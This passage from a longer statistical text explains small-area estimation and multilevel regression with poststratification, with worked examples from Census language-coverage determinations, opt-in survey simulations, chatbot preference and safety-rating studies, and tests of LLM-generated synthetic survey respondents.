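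The illiteracy test shows how badly direct estimates can fail. Suppose a county's sample includes ten citizens with limited English from one group. If none of them is illiterate, the unweighted direct estimate is 0%, and if one is, it is 10%. The estimate can't fall between those values, but the threshold, 1.31%, does. If the true rate is 5%, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten is illiterate and the county wrongly fails the test.

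The Bureau has therefore used small-area models since 2011. The 2021 version estimates the share of a group's adults in a place who are citizens, the share of those citizens who have limited English, and the share of those with limited English who are illiterate. Each share has an equation like the unit-level one above, with a group effect for each place. The Bureau then multiplies the shares by a direct estimate of the number of adults.

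If a county has 4,000 adults from a group, 60% of them are citizens, and 30% of those citizens have limited English, then the county has 720 such citizens. If it has 12,000 voting-age citizens in total, those 720 make up 6%, enough to pass the first test.

The Bureau fits the models separately for each language group, so an estimate for Vietnamese Americans in a Texas county draws on data about Vietnamese Americans elsewhere, not about their Mexican American neighbours. This assumes that a group behaves similarly from place to place. The predictors include the group's figures in the rest of the state and the share of local people who speak a language other than English at home. For Asian and Hispanic groups, the Bureau also considered how many residents were born abroad and how long they had lived in the country, and for Native groups it considered education and poverty.

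The Bureau uses simpler models for groups with less data. It first drops the links between the three group effects, then some of the predictors, then all the predictors. For some small Native groups, a proportion was close to 0% or 100% almost everywhere, so the Bureau fitted a single rate to the whole group, which gives every place the same proportion. This is sensible if the places are alike, but it would hide a village where many elders speak little English.

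When the Census Bureau fitted the models in 2016, it left out places with fewer than five respondents from a group, or in some cases fewer than three. In 2021 it dropped this minimum and used every place with at least one respondent. The Bureau later found that an error had left blank some values that the model should have predicted for the Houma and for unspecified Alaska Native tribes. It concluded that none of the missing values would have changed a determination.

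The models made the estimates much more stable, and most determinations came out as they would have with direct estimates. In some cases, though, only the model led to coverage, and in others only the direct estimate would have. As an example of the second, suppose 7% of a county's voting-age citizens appear to be group members with limited English, but the model predicts 3% and gives the county's own data a weight of 0.4. The combined estimate is 4.6%, and the group misses the threshold because similar places have fewer such voters. That may well be the better estimate, but if the county really is unusual, its voters miss out on coverage because of a method that improves estimates elsewhere.

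They also can't appeal. The federal regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Effective date; list of covered jurisdictions* makes the determinations unreviewable in any court.

In the latest published round, dated 8 December 2021, the Census Bureau (2021) listed 331 counties and smaller units (about 4% of the total) and three states. The covered groups had 24.2 million voting-age citizens in those places, including about 237,000 American Indians and Alaska Natives. The 2016 list had 263 places and 19.8 million people. The next round is due in 2026. Advancing Justice | AAJC's *Jurisdictions and Languages that Just Missed Coverage in 2021 Section 203 Determinations* (2022) identifies groups that came close to qualifying and urges local officials to start helping them before the law requires it. This is a good approach because a group whose estimate falls just under a threshold may actually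 be above it.

### Borrowing from a large but biased sample

The Census Bureau borrows data from other places within a well-designed survey. Makers of value datasets more often have many volunteers and, at best, a much smaller random sample. In August 2026, Kawano and colleagues tested how well small-area methods work with that combination.

The researchers treated 1,475,631 records from the 2023 American Community Survey in California as a complete population, so they knew the right answer for each of the state's 281 areas. They estimated the answers to a yes-or-no question about public health coverage, which split the population about 60 to 40. They drew a random sample of about 7,264 people, or about 26 per area, and an opt-in sample of about 74,000, and repeated this 100 times.

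People with low incomes were more likely to enter the opt-in sample. The methods could use age, race and sex but not income, much as an analyst of chatbot ratings may know participants' ages but not how they feel about technology. The researchers set the bias at three levels, based on errors that an earlier study had found in real opt-in surveys:

| Bias level | Error of the opt-in average | Effective sample size |
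|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 3.0 points | about 255 |
| Typical | 6.1 points | about 64 |
| Extreme | 19.0 points | about 7 |

The effective sample sizes come from Meng's formula, which uses the data defect correlation. At the typical level of that correlation, an estimate from the 74,000 volunteers is about as accurate as one from 64 randomly chosen people.

Kawano and colleagues compared twelve methods. The next table shows the typical error per area for seven of them, in percentage points, converted from the study's mean squared errors.

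| Method | Sample used | Favourable | Typical | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | Random | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Unit-level model | Random | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Multilevel regression with poststratification | Opt-in | 3.5 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| Unit-level model, volunteers weighted by age, race and sex | Both | 3.3 | 5.4 | 16.8 |
| The same, with weights that also use the answer | Both | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
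| Model that trusts volunteers only as far as they match the random sample | Both | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Weighted average of the two samples' direct estimates | Both | 7.4 | 8.0 | 10.8 |

Borrowing between areas more than halved the error of the random sample. Part of this gain probably reflects an unusually poor direct estimate, since the usual formula gives an error of only about 10 points for 26 randomly chosen people. But a unit-level model's error, 5.7 points, is lower than that too.

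The volunteers were useful at the favourable level but made little difference at the typical level unless the method included a way to check their answers. At the extreme level, most methods that relied on volunteers did worse than the direct estimate from 26 people, and the uncertainty ranges from those methods almost never contained the true value. Weighting by age, race and sex couldn't help much, because those traits were only loosely related to why people had joined.

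The method that clearly performed best compares the volunteers' answers, as well as their traits, with those of a random sample. Suppose that among women of one age and race, 60% of the random sample say yes but only 45% of the volunteers do. Women who say yes must then be less likely to volunteer, so the method gives more weight to those who did. It had the lowest error at every level, though its uncertainty ranges were too narrow when the bias was extreme. It works only if the random sample answered the same question as the volunteers.

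The more cautious alternative fits a separate regression to each sample and gives the volunteers' answers less weight the more the two regressions disagree, from nearly full weight down to none. When the bias was extreme, the method gave them almost no weight and did as well as the random sample alone. An older version of this rule was too strict and discarded almost all of the volunteers' information at every level of bias. Kawano and colleagues recommend the cautious method when the random sample lacks the question of interest, which is puzzling because the method as they define it needs the random sample's answers to that question.

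With accurate population counts, the opt-in sample alone gave errors of 3.5 and 5.5 points at the two milder levels, as good as or better than the model of the random sample. At the extreme level, the error was 17.5 points. An analyst with no random sample has no good way to tell which row of the first table applies, and Kawano and colleagues say a practical test of opt-in data quality is one of the main things still missing.

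Preference datasets would therefore benefit most from adding a modest random sample of people who answer some of the same questions. Anthropic could put a few of its interview questions to randomly selected people, including some who have never used Claude. Live chats with several models, as in PRISM, would be harder to include in an ordinary survey, but a random sample could rate a fixed set of replies that the volunteers also rate. In the simulation, a random sample a tenth the size of the opt-in sample was enough to make the volunteers' answers useful, even at the extreme level.

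The simulation was an easier case than reality because everyone in its simulated California had some chance of volunteering, and the random sample drew from all 281 areas. If a random sample leaves out people who are offline or who speak none of the survey's languages, it can't be used to correct the volunteers' answers to account for those people.

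## Multilevel regression with poststratification, step by step

A small-area model makes estimates for small groups more stable, but a survey may also have reached the wrong mix of people, such as too many young graduates. Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) addresses both problems. The analyst models individual answers, predicts the answer for each kind of person in the population, and averages the predictions, weighting each by the number of people of that kind.

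The method comes from election polling. Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, combined small-area estimation models with population counts and applied them to US pre-election polls. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, compared estimates from the method with the state results of the 1988 and 1992 elections. They expected it to be most useful for measuring each state's opinion on issues, which no election measures.

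### From traits to a weighted average

The analyst begins by choosing traits that predict both how people answer and who takes part. Age belongs in the model if young people answer the survey more often than old people and the two groups disagree on the question. If they agree, having too many young people doesn't skew the result. Each trait also needs matching categories in the survey and in the population data, which rules out many good predictors. In *PluriHarms* (2026), for example, raters' political affiliation and the importance they gave to religion helped predict which kinds of content they found harmful, but censuses rarely ask about either.

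Each combination of the chosen traits is a cell. A tutorial for the statistics package marginaleffects uses an invented survey of 1,000 people in 40 American cities. Two age bands, two levels of education and 40 cities make 160 cells, with an average of about six respondents each. The analyst lists every cell in a poststratification table, with the number of people in the population who belong to it.

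The next step is to fit a multilevel model to the respondents' answers. It is a unit-level model like those described earlier, here with an effect for each trait:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + age effect + education effect + city effect

Here p is the chance that someone in a cell agrees, and the model partially pools the city effects. In *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) suggest refining the model for ordered traits such as age by pooling each age band mainly with its neighbours, since people of 70 probably have more in common with people of 60 than with people of 20.

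The fitted model gives a prediction for every cell, including empty ones. The analyst then averages the predictions:

estimate = Σ (N × p) / Σ N

N is the number of people in a cell, and the sums run over all the cells in the population or group of interest. The same predictions can therefore give an estimate for a whole country, one city, or older women with little schooling.

The last step is to work out the uncertainty. The software usually produces many sets of effects, say 1,000, that are all plausible given the answers. The analyst repeats the prediction and averaging for each set, and the middle 95% of the results form the uncertainty range.

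### Four cells worked by hand

Suppose 200 people in a country answer an online survey that asks whether they agree with a statement. Older people with little schooling make up 35% of the country's population, but only two of them respond, and neither agrees.

| Cell | Share of population | Respondents | Agree | Own answers | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, less schooling | 20% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 56% |
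| Younger, more schooling | 30% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 43% |
| Older, less schooling | 35% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 60% |
| Older, more schooling | 15% | 48 | 24 | 50% | 47% |

The raw mean is 94 out of 200, or 47%. Half of these respondents are younger people with more schooling, who make up only 30% of the population.

Plain poststratification weights each cell's own answers by its share of the population:

0.20 × 60% + 0.30 × 40% + 0.35 × 0% + 0.15 × 50% = 31.5%

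The mix of people now matches the population, but two respondents determine more than a third of the result. A common fix is to merge their cell with another. Merging the two older cells gives 48% agreement among older people and 48% overall. But the merged cell hides any difference by schooling among older people, and among younger people, those with less schooling agree much more often.

MRP uses that difference. In a model with effects for age and education, suppose the effects of each trait have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. (With only two categories per trait, the data can hardly determine this figure, so the example fixes it.) The best-fitting constant is 0.047. Being older adds 0.086 and having less schooling adds 0.261, while being younger or having more schooling subtracts the same amounts. For the nearly empty cell, the sum is 0.394, which corresponds to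 60% agreement. The weighted average is

0.20 × 56% + 0.30 × 43% + 0.35 × 60% + 0.15 × 47% = 52%

The next table shows what happens to each method if the two older respondents with less schooling had both agreed instead.

| Method | Neither agrees | Both agree |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | 47% | 48% |
| Plain poststratification | 31.5% | 66.5% |
| Poststratification with merged older cells | 48% | 50% |
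| MRP | 52% | 55% |

The plain poststratification estimate swings by 35 points and the MRP estimate by 3, but the MRP estimate is still far from certain. Its 95% range runs from about 43% to 61%, and the range for the nearly empty cell runs from about 41% to 76%. Both ranges assume that education matters as much among older people as among younger ones, and two respondents are too few to test that.

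### People who did not answer

MRP, like ordinary poststratification, assumes that the people in each cell who answered resemble those who did not, or, as Gao and colleagues put it, that the sample is representative within every cell. A cell can have too few or too many respondents without breaking this assumption. It fails if, among people with the same traits, the likelihood of taking part is related to how they would answer. Wu and Stephenson warn that MRP can then be biased.

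In the example, suppose that only 20% of older people with less schooling are online, and that the model's 60% is exactly right for them. If 40% of the offline members of the cell agree, the cell's true agreement is

0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 40% = 44%

The model is 16 points too high for the cell. Because the cell makes up 35% of the population, the overall estimate of 52% is also too high, by nearly 6 points. (The raw mean, 47%, happens to be closer.)

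An online survey has no offline respondents, so a model fitted to it cannot estimate the effect of being offline, even if internet access is added as a trait. Estimating that effect requires at least a few answers from offline people, collected in some other way. Adding traits correlated with internet access, such as income or living in the countryside, helps to the extent that offline people differ because they are poorer or more rural.

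### When the population table is missing

The averaging formula needs a count for every cell, but governments often do not publish these counts. Privacy rules usually limit census tables for small areas to combinations of a few traits. A statistics office may publish age by gender and education by gender for each town, but not all three traits together.

Some traits are missing from the census altogether. The US census does not ask about religion, and India's 2011 census counted the Scheduled Castes and Tribes but no other castes. If religion is in the model but not in the census table, the analyst has predictions for each religious group but no population counts to weight them by. Most analysts would then drop religion from the model. Suppose the 1% group in the invented survey is a religious one. Without religion in the model, its 20 members would get the same predictions as anyone else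 of their age and education, around 50%, although 80% of them agree with the statement. A better regression cannot fix this because the missing information is about the population rather than people's answers.

For larger areas, a sample of individual census records often solves the problem, since the analyst can count people by any combination of traits in the records. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) re-analyses a 2010 study by Kastellec, Lax and Phillips of support for same-sex marriage in US states. That study combined five national polls from 2004 with population counts from a 5% sample of the 2000 census. Such samples help less with small towns and small minorities, and they cannot provide counts for traits the census did not record.

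Wu and Stephenson describe another option, which avoids census tables by grouping respondents with the same survey weight into a cell. It suits a survey whose designers calculated good weights, but a collection of volunteers' chatbot ratings usually has none.

### Building a synthetic table

When only separate totals are available, analysts can build a synthetic table that estimates how the traits combine. Suppose a census counts the invented group and older people, who make up 40% of the population, but does not say how many group members are older. In fact, two-thirds are. In the group, 90% of older members and 60% of younger ones agree with the statement, which gives the same 80% overall as before. Among everyone else, half agree, whatever their age. Suppose also that the model has estimated all these agreement rates correctly, which would be difficult with only 20 group members in the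 survey.

The simplest repair is to assume that the traits are independent, so that 40% of the group is older, as in the whole population. The estimate for the group is then 0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 60% = 72%, which is 8 points too low.

Raking uses the survey to estimate how the traits are related. Suppose 14 of the group's 20 respondents are older, but only 30% of all respondents are. The analyst scales up the older respondents until they make up 40% of the total, then rescales the group until it makes up 1% again, and repeats both steps until both percentages hold. In the resulting table, about 78% of the group is older, and the estimate is about 84%. This is closer to the truth, but it relies on the ages of 20 people.

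Imputation uses a different survey that recorded the missing trait. The analyst models how religion, for example, depends on age, gender and education, then uses the model to divide each census cell by religion. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, points out that raking and imputation both assume that traits are related in the population as they are in the survey. Analysts usually apply one national pattern to every area because local samples are too small. That is a strong assumption for a minority that is young and urban in one region and old and rural in another. Political scientists also tend to ignore the uncertainty in the synthetic table, so their published ranges are too narrow.

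### Marbach's bounds

Instead of choosing one synthetic table, Marbach proposes calculating the estimate for all possible ones and reporting the lowest and highest results. For the invented group there is only one unknown, the share of the population that is both older and in the group. With t for that share, the published totals determine everything else:

| | In the group | Everyone else | Published total |
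|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 1% − t | 59% + t | 60% |
| Older | t | 40% − t | 40% |
| Published total | 1% | 99% | 100% |

No cell can be negative, so t lies between 0% and 1%. If t is 0%, the whole group is younger and its agreement is 60%. If t is 1%, the whole group is older and its agreement is 90%. Without the missing table, the group's agreement is therefore uncertain by 30 points, while agreement in the whole population still lies between 50.1% and 50.4%.

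With more traits there are many unknowns, and a computer has to find the limits. With π for a cell's unknown share of the population and y for the model's prediction, it solves two problems:

lower bound = the smallest possible Σ (π × y)

upper bound = the largest possible Σ (π × y)

In both, the shares must be zero or more, add up to 100%, and match every published total. Because the sum and the conditions are linear, these are linear programmes, and standard software reliably finds their exact solutions. The range between the bounds contains exactly the values that are possible given the published totals. The analyst can narrow it by adding facts, for instance that no child under ten has a doctorate.

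The bounds account only for uncertainty about the table. To include uncertainty from the survey as well, Marbach solves both programmes for each of the model's 1,000 plausible sets of predictions. The results still depend on the model and on the assumption that respondents resemble the other people in their cells.

Marbach tried this on four Swiss referendums, including a ban on new minarets and a rise in value-added tax. The Swiss census cross-tabulates age, gender and education in each of the 26 cantons but does not record party preference, so he took each canton's party shares from election results. On average the bounds were only 1.6 percentage points apart. In three of the four referendums, even the values within the bounds that were furthest from the actual votes had a smaller average squared error than ordinary MRP without party in the table.

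The bounds were narrow partly because the model assumed that party has the same effect for men and women, young and old, and people at every level of education. When Marbach let the effect vary with those traits, the average width rose to 4.6 points. Narrow bounds can therefore result from a restrictive model as well as from informative data.

His American example is less encouraging. The US census does not cross-tabulate race, gender, education and age for state senate districts, and Leemann and Wasserfallen had reported that adding age through a synthetic table improved estimates of support for same-sex marriage. Marbach found a coding error that gave every age group the effect of the next younger one, and correcting it removed the improvement.

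Bounds would be easy to add to the ten studies Marbach lists that use synthetic tables, one of which, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), concerns AI. But an analyst cannot use bounds alone to decide which value to publish, and Marbach warns against just using the midpoint. Calculating bounds also requires at least a total for the missing trait. If nobody has counted a religious group, the analyst has to borrow a figure from another source or set a plausible range for it.

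### HUMAINE: ratings of chatbots adjusted to the population

HUMAINE, a project of the research marketplace Prolific, is the largest attempt to apply these ideas to preferences about AI. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 language models. Participants chose a topic and sent at least three messages, each to two unnamed models at once. They then said which model was better overall and on four specific qualities, or declared a tie.

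The researchers recruited from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and aimed for similar numbers in each. Each group provided between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Supporters of small parties and members of ethnic minorities were therefore heavily overrepresented, which improves the estimates for them but makes the raw total misleading.

The statistical model gives every chatbot an overall skill score and adjusts it for each age, ethnic and political group, with partial pooling. To return to the population, Petrova and colleagues average the adjustments by population share:

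population skill = overall skill + scaled sum of the average age, ethnicity and politics adjustments

This differs from textbook MRP because it uses separate totals for age, ethnicity and politics instead of a count for every combination. The shortcut is harmless in this model because the adjustments are added together, so their average is the same however the traits combine. Petrova and colleagues describe the weights as census data, but neither country's census collects data on party, so the political shares must come from another source.

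Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Newer models have since overtaken all 28, so the differences between groups are of more lasting interest. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but among people aged 55 or over it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. A leaderboard that relied on young volunteers would have overrated it. Petrova and colleagues don't give a ranking without the population adjustment, so it is unclear how much the adjustment changed the overall order.

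Adding up separate adjustments also means that the model has no term for a view specific to older Black Britons, for example. The researchers looked for such patterns in how often people declared ties. Combinations of two traits accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation between cells, depending on the country and the traits. The largest deviation, 8.5 percentage points, was for politics and ethnicity in the United Kingdom, but some of those cells were tiny, with only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK. Petrova and colleagues left combinations out of the model partly because nearly half of the cells that cross all three traits had fewer than 100 observations. Partial pooling is designed for sparse cells like these, so a model that included combinations would have been worth trying.

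A pilot study for HUMAINE, with 514 Americans, also adjusted ratings to the national population. Petrova and colleagues call the method "multiple regression with poststratification" (MRP). Taken literally, that name means poststratification without the multilevel model, and their description doesn't mention partial pooling.

### Safety ratings without population counts

Other researchers have used multilevel models without poststratification. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) studied 252 raters in the United States and India who judged whether a chatbot's replies in 1,340 conversations were safe. The researchers' models have a separate effect for every rater and every conversation, because some people are stricter than others and some conversations are worse. They found that race and gender mattered more in combination than separately.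 South Asian women, for instance, were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were less likely to call one unsafe.

The models partially pool raters and conversations, but they treat race, gender, age and education as ordinary regression terms, so estimates for small groups are easily distorted by chance. Homan and colleagues report that education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters, of whom there were ten. Each rater in the study judged about 400 conversations on average, so this estimate may draw on thousands of ratings, but they come from only ten people, whom the comparison by education divides into even smaller groups.

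Weighting by population counts can change whether a majority appears to find a conversation unsafe. In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responds cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% reported this as unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters, so about half of the two groups combined reported it. In a population with five White people for every Black person, roughly the American ratio, the figure would be 42%. Poststratification describes that population more accurately, but it also turns a nearly even split into a majority who did not report the conversation as unsafe. A developer would need the figures for each group as well as the total.

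*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported raters' demographic traits as well as where they came from. Only one of the original studies used multilevel regression to examine culture's influence. Others relied on averages, majority votes or measures of agreement between raters. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which introduced one of the eight datasets, tested age, gender and ethnicity separately with simple rank tests.

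Saakyan and colleagues fitted multilevel models to all eight datasets. In six of them, adding raters' cultural zone (a group of countries with similar values) to their demographic traits improved the predictions. But demographic traits and cultural zones each reduced the unexplained differences between raters by only about 5% on average. Most of the disagreement is therefore between people of the same age, gender, ethnicity or culture, which limits how much weighting by these traits can correct.

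Weights can also correct for researchers' own choices about whom to ask. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) estimate the average ratings of demographic groups by combining a language model's guesses with a limited number of human ratings. They collect more human ratings from groups for which the model does badly, then give less weight to ratings that were more likely to be collected. This weighting doesn't correct for differences between the available raters and the population.

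| Study | What the model partially pools | Population counts |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE, main study | Adjustments for each demographic group | Separate totals for age, ethnicity and politics |
| HUMAINE, pilot | None described | Yes |
| Homan and colleagues | Raters and conversations | None |
| Saakyan and colleagues | Raters and rated items | None |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | Nothing | None |

Full MRP, with a multilevel model and a count for every cell, thus remains rare in research on AI preferences. The American part of the data from Homan and colleagues would suit it fairly well, because US census records include age, sex, race and education. The Indian part would be harder to use, because the dataset's ethnicity category, "South Asian", applies to almost everyone in India, and the raters were not asked about caste or religion.

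## Testing whether an estimate for a sparse group can be trusted

Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) gives a percentage for every group, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether it is based on 500 respondents from that group or none. An analyst can check how much the group's own answers contributed to the estimate. The other tests assess the method rather than the individual estimate, by applying it to groups or populations whose true answers the analyst already knows. Their results apply to a sparse group only if it resembles the groups in the test.

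### How much the group's own answers contribute

In the Fay–Herriot model, the weight on the direct estimate measures how much the group's own answers contribute to its final estimate. For the invented group, this weight is 0.31 with 20 respondents and 0.10 with 5. MRP software usually doesn't report such a weight, but an analyst can reverse the group's answers, refit the model and see how far the estimate moves.

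If 4 of the 20 respondents agree instead of 16, the group's own result falls from 80% to 20%, but the Fay–Herriot estimate falls only from 59% to 41%. With 5 respondents, if 1 agrees instead of 4, the estimate falls only from 53% to 47%, so a dataset would report nearly the same figure for the group even if most respondents had given the opposite answer.

It is acceptable for a group's own respondents to contribute little to its estimate if the model predicts such groups well, but a large contribution can do harm if the respondents are unusual. Auslen (2024), in *Improving Subnational Opinion Estimation from Cluster-Sampled Polls*, used MRP to estimate opposition to an abortion ban in each US state from a 1980 Gallup poll of 1,602 people. The model implausibly ranked Utah as the state most opposed to a ban. Only two Utahns had answered the question, both opposing a ban, and all five in the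 poll seem to have come from the same medium-sized city. Gallup had picked the city to help represent the nation, but the model treated its residents as evidence about the whole state.

In simulations, Auslen found that adding surveys clearly improved such estimates only when the surveys covered new places, not when they just added people from the same ones. Similarly, an analyst may learn little more about a religious minority from 20 members of one congregation than from a handful. Analysts should therefore report both the number of respondents in a group and the number of places or recruitment channels they came from.

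### Hiding a group and predicting it

To test how well a model estimates a group with no respondents, an analyst can delete the answers of a group that has many, fit the model to everyone else and compare its prediction with the deleted answers. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, November 2026) reports a large test of this kind using the Korea Media Panel Survey, which records whether people use services such as YouTube, messengers and AI. Kim registered ten methods, the measures of error and the rule for declaring a winner before the test, but had already worked with the data and run a pilot with 100 respondents.

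Kim divided the 2024 survey's 8,675 usable respondents into 14 groups by sex and seven age bands. For each of five sample sizes from 50 to 800, Kim drew 200 random samples, applied every method to each one and compared the results with those of the full survey. The table gives the average error per group, in percentage points, for the six questions asked every year.

| Method | 50 respondents | 100 | 800 |
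|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 13.0 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| Direct estimate after raking to totals for sex, age and education | 13.0 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| Simple regression on age and sex | 10.6 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| Shrinkage towards an overall average (beta-binomial) | 10.2 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| MRP | 8.8 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| The previous year's survey, unchanged | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| The previous year's survey, updated with the new answers | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
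| Synthetic respondents as a fixed prior | 10.3 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| Synthetic respondents, corrected for bias | 8.7 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| The overall average for every group | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.3 |

Each group here is a single cell, so poststratification has no effect and the comparison tests only the multilevel regression. With 100 respondents, MRP was about as accurate as direct estimates would be with 384. Kim had expected direct estimates to match MRP's accuracy somewhere between 200 and 400 respondents, but MRP was still 1.7 points more accurate at 800.

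The previous year's survey did so well because it had 9,699 respondents. When Kim drew equally small samples from it, they were less accurate than MRP at every size. A large old survey that includes a sparse group may therefore be more useful than a small new one, at least for questions on which people change their minds slowly.

With 800 respondents, MRP was off by 3.0 points on average, but by 19.5 points for the group it estimated worst.

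Kim then hid each of the 14 groups in turn. For the hidden groups, MRP's error fell from 11.1 points with 50 respondents to 4.6 with 800. With 800, its estimate for a hidden group was about as accurate as a direct estimate from that group's own respondents. The error from shrinkage without age and sex fell only from 14.2 to 12.6 points, which is slightly worse than using everyone's average (12.1).

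When Kim hid men in their twenties, MRP could still draw on data from women in their twenties, who presumably use YouTube to a similar extent. Hiding everyone in their twenties would have been a harder test. MRP may have no similar group to draw on when estimating the values of a religious minority that no survey has reached.

### Synthetic respondents

Some researchers want to fill such gaps with synthetic respondents, which are language models that answer survey questions as if they were the people described to them. Kim used answers from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's K-EXAONE, each of which had taken the survey as about 8,000 personas from NVIDIA's public Korean set. On their own, these answers missed the real figures by about 14 points per group, a larger error than using the overall average as the estimate for each group.

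Combining them with real answers can help, depending on how the analyst does it. The table shows the average error for hidden groups.

| Use of synthetic answers | 50 respondents | 800 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| None (MRP alone) | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Fixed prior, K-EXAONE | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Corrected for bias, K-EXAONE | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| Covariate in MRP, K-EXAONE | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Covariate in MRP, Gemini | 8.3 | 3.7 |

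A fixed prior is a starting estimate for each group, which the group's own answers then revise:

estimate = (respondents who say yes + κ × synthetic share) / (respondents + κ)

Here κ is the number of real respondents that the synthetic answer counts as. Suppose that the synthetic share is 50% and κ is 10. If 16 of a group's 20 respondents say yes, the estimate is (16 + 5) / 30, or 70%. If the group has no respondents, the estimate is 5 / 10, or 50%. Interviewing more people in other groups can change κ, but the estimate for the unseen group is 0.5κ / κ, which stays at 50% however large the survey becomes. When Kim used the previous year's survey as the prior, the estimates for unseen groups also stayed at their starting values, but those values were good.

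To correct for bias instead, Kim measured the error in the synthetic answers for groups that had respondents, modeled how it varied with age, and subtracted the expected error from every group's estimate. This also works for groups without respondents, but a small sample gives a poor estimate of the error. With 100 respondents, the correction raised the error of the previous survey, which was already accurate, from 3.7 to 5.6 points.

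The third approach makes the synthetic answers a covariate, one more predictor in the MRP model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + sex effect + age effect + γ × (synthetic value − average synthetic value)

The synthetic value is the synthetic percentage for the group, on the same logarithmic scale as the left side. The model estimates γ from the groups with respondents. If the synthetic answers don't help there, γ stays close to zero and the result is close to ordinary MRP. If the synthetic answers are too high by the same amount in every group, subtracting their average removes the error. If they exaggerate the differences between groups, a smaller γ shrinks those differences. The synthetic answers therefore only need the right pattern across groups. Gemini's answers apparently had a more useful pattern than K-EXAONE's, although Gemini's were less accurate after the bias correction.

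This result is promising but exploratory, because Kim built the covariate version after seeing the main results. Some of the gain is possible without synthetic data. With 50 respondents, an MRP model that shares information between neighbouring age bands and lets the effect of age differ by sex had an error of 9.9 points, compared with 11.1 for the basic model. Adding Gemini's answers to the basic model gave an error 1.5 points lower than this richer model's, but the basic model with K-EXAONE's answers was no more accurate than the richer model.

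The persona set also contained nobody under 19. The survey's youngest group runs from 10 to 19, so all the synthetic "teenagers" were 19, compared with only 15.5% of the group's real members. K-EXAONE's answers for them differed by 7.5 points from those of real 19-year-olds and by 12.9 points from those of people aged 18 and under. The first figure is rough because there were only 75 real 19-year-olds. Neither reweighting the existing personas nor using a better language model can supply the missing ages. Anyone planning to use synthetic respondents for a minority should first check whether the persona set includes its members and describes the traits that set them apart.

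Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, and little of it concerns groups without respondents. Kim lists four studies by other teams that combine synthetic and human answers, but none predicts the answers of a group with no human respondents. In the most favourable of the four, Huang and colleagues turn simulated answers into uncertainty ranges with a coverage guarantee, but the guarantee holds only on average and the ranges describe whole populations. Gordon and colleagues put synthetic answers through the same MRP procedure as the answers of 996 people, and the error remained, which is unsurprising because poststratification corrects the mix of people, not wrong answers.

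Direct tests on minorities give further reason for caution. In the Singapore study, untrained models did worse for one Malay group than for one Chinese group, and Asseri and Asseri found that a model understated the gap between Saudis and Americans. A covariate could correct such an error if the error were the same for all groups. But if a language model's predictions are realistic for the majority and stereotyped for a minority, γ will reflect their accuracy for the majority, and the MRP model will rely on the stereotyped predictions too.

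### Testing the method on an invented population

In a simulation, analysts set the true values themselves, draw samples and check how close a method's estimates come to those values. Si (2022), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, created a population of 50,000 from 2,845 respondents to a Michigan health survey. Si gave each person an artificial score that depended on age, race, education and income, with the effect of education differing by age and the effect of income differing by race. Si then drew 200 samples of 1,000 from the 65% of people with internet access at home, taking 31% of those aged 25 to 34 but 5% of those aged 65 or over.

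The table shows interval coverage, which is how often the 95% range contained the true value. In the middle column, the model omits the two interactions, so it assumes that education has the same effect at every age and that income has the same effect for every race. The model in the last column adds each cell's estimated chance of taking part as a predictor, which Si recommends.

| Age | Correct model | Interactions omitted | Omitted, with chance of taking part added |
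|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| 25–34 | 95% | 78% | 85% |
| 35–44 | 92% | 88% | 89% |
| 45–54 | 96% | 89% | 60% |
| 55–64 | 94% | 87% | 92% |
| 65 and over | 94% | 13% | 81% |

The method worked well even for the oldest group when the model was correct, but it failed badly for the people the sample had mostly missed when the model left out the interactions. The estimates for different groups came out too similar, probably because the model shrank them too far towards the overall mean. When the traits in a model explain little of the variation between cells, the model can shrink real differences as if they were noise. Si found the same problem when re-running an earlier study that had reported poor results for MRP.

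The improved version had better coverage for the oldest group, but coverage for people aged 45 to 54 fell from 89% to 60%. An analyst who looked only at the average over all ages would have missed this drop.

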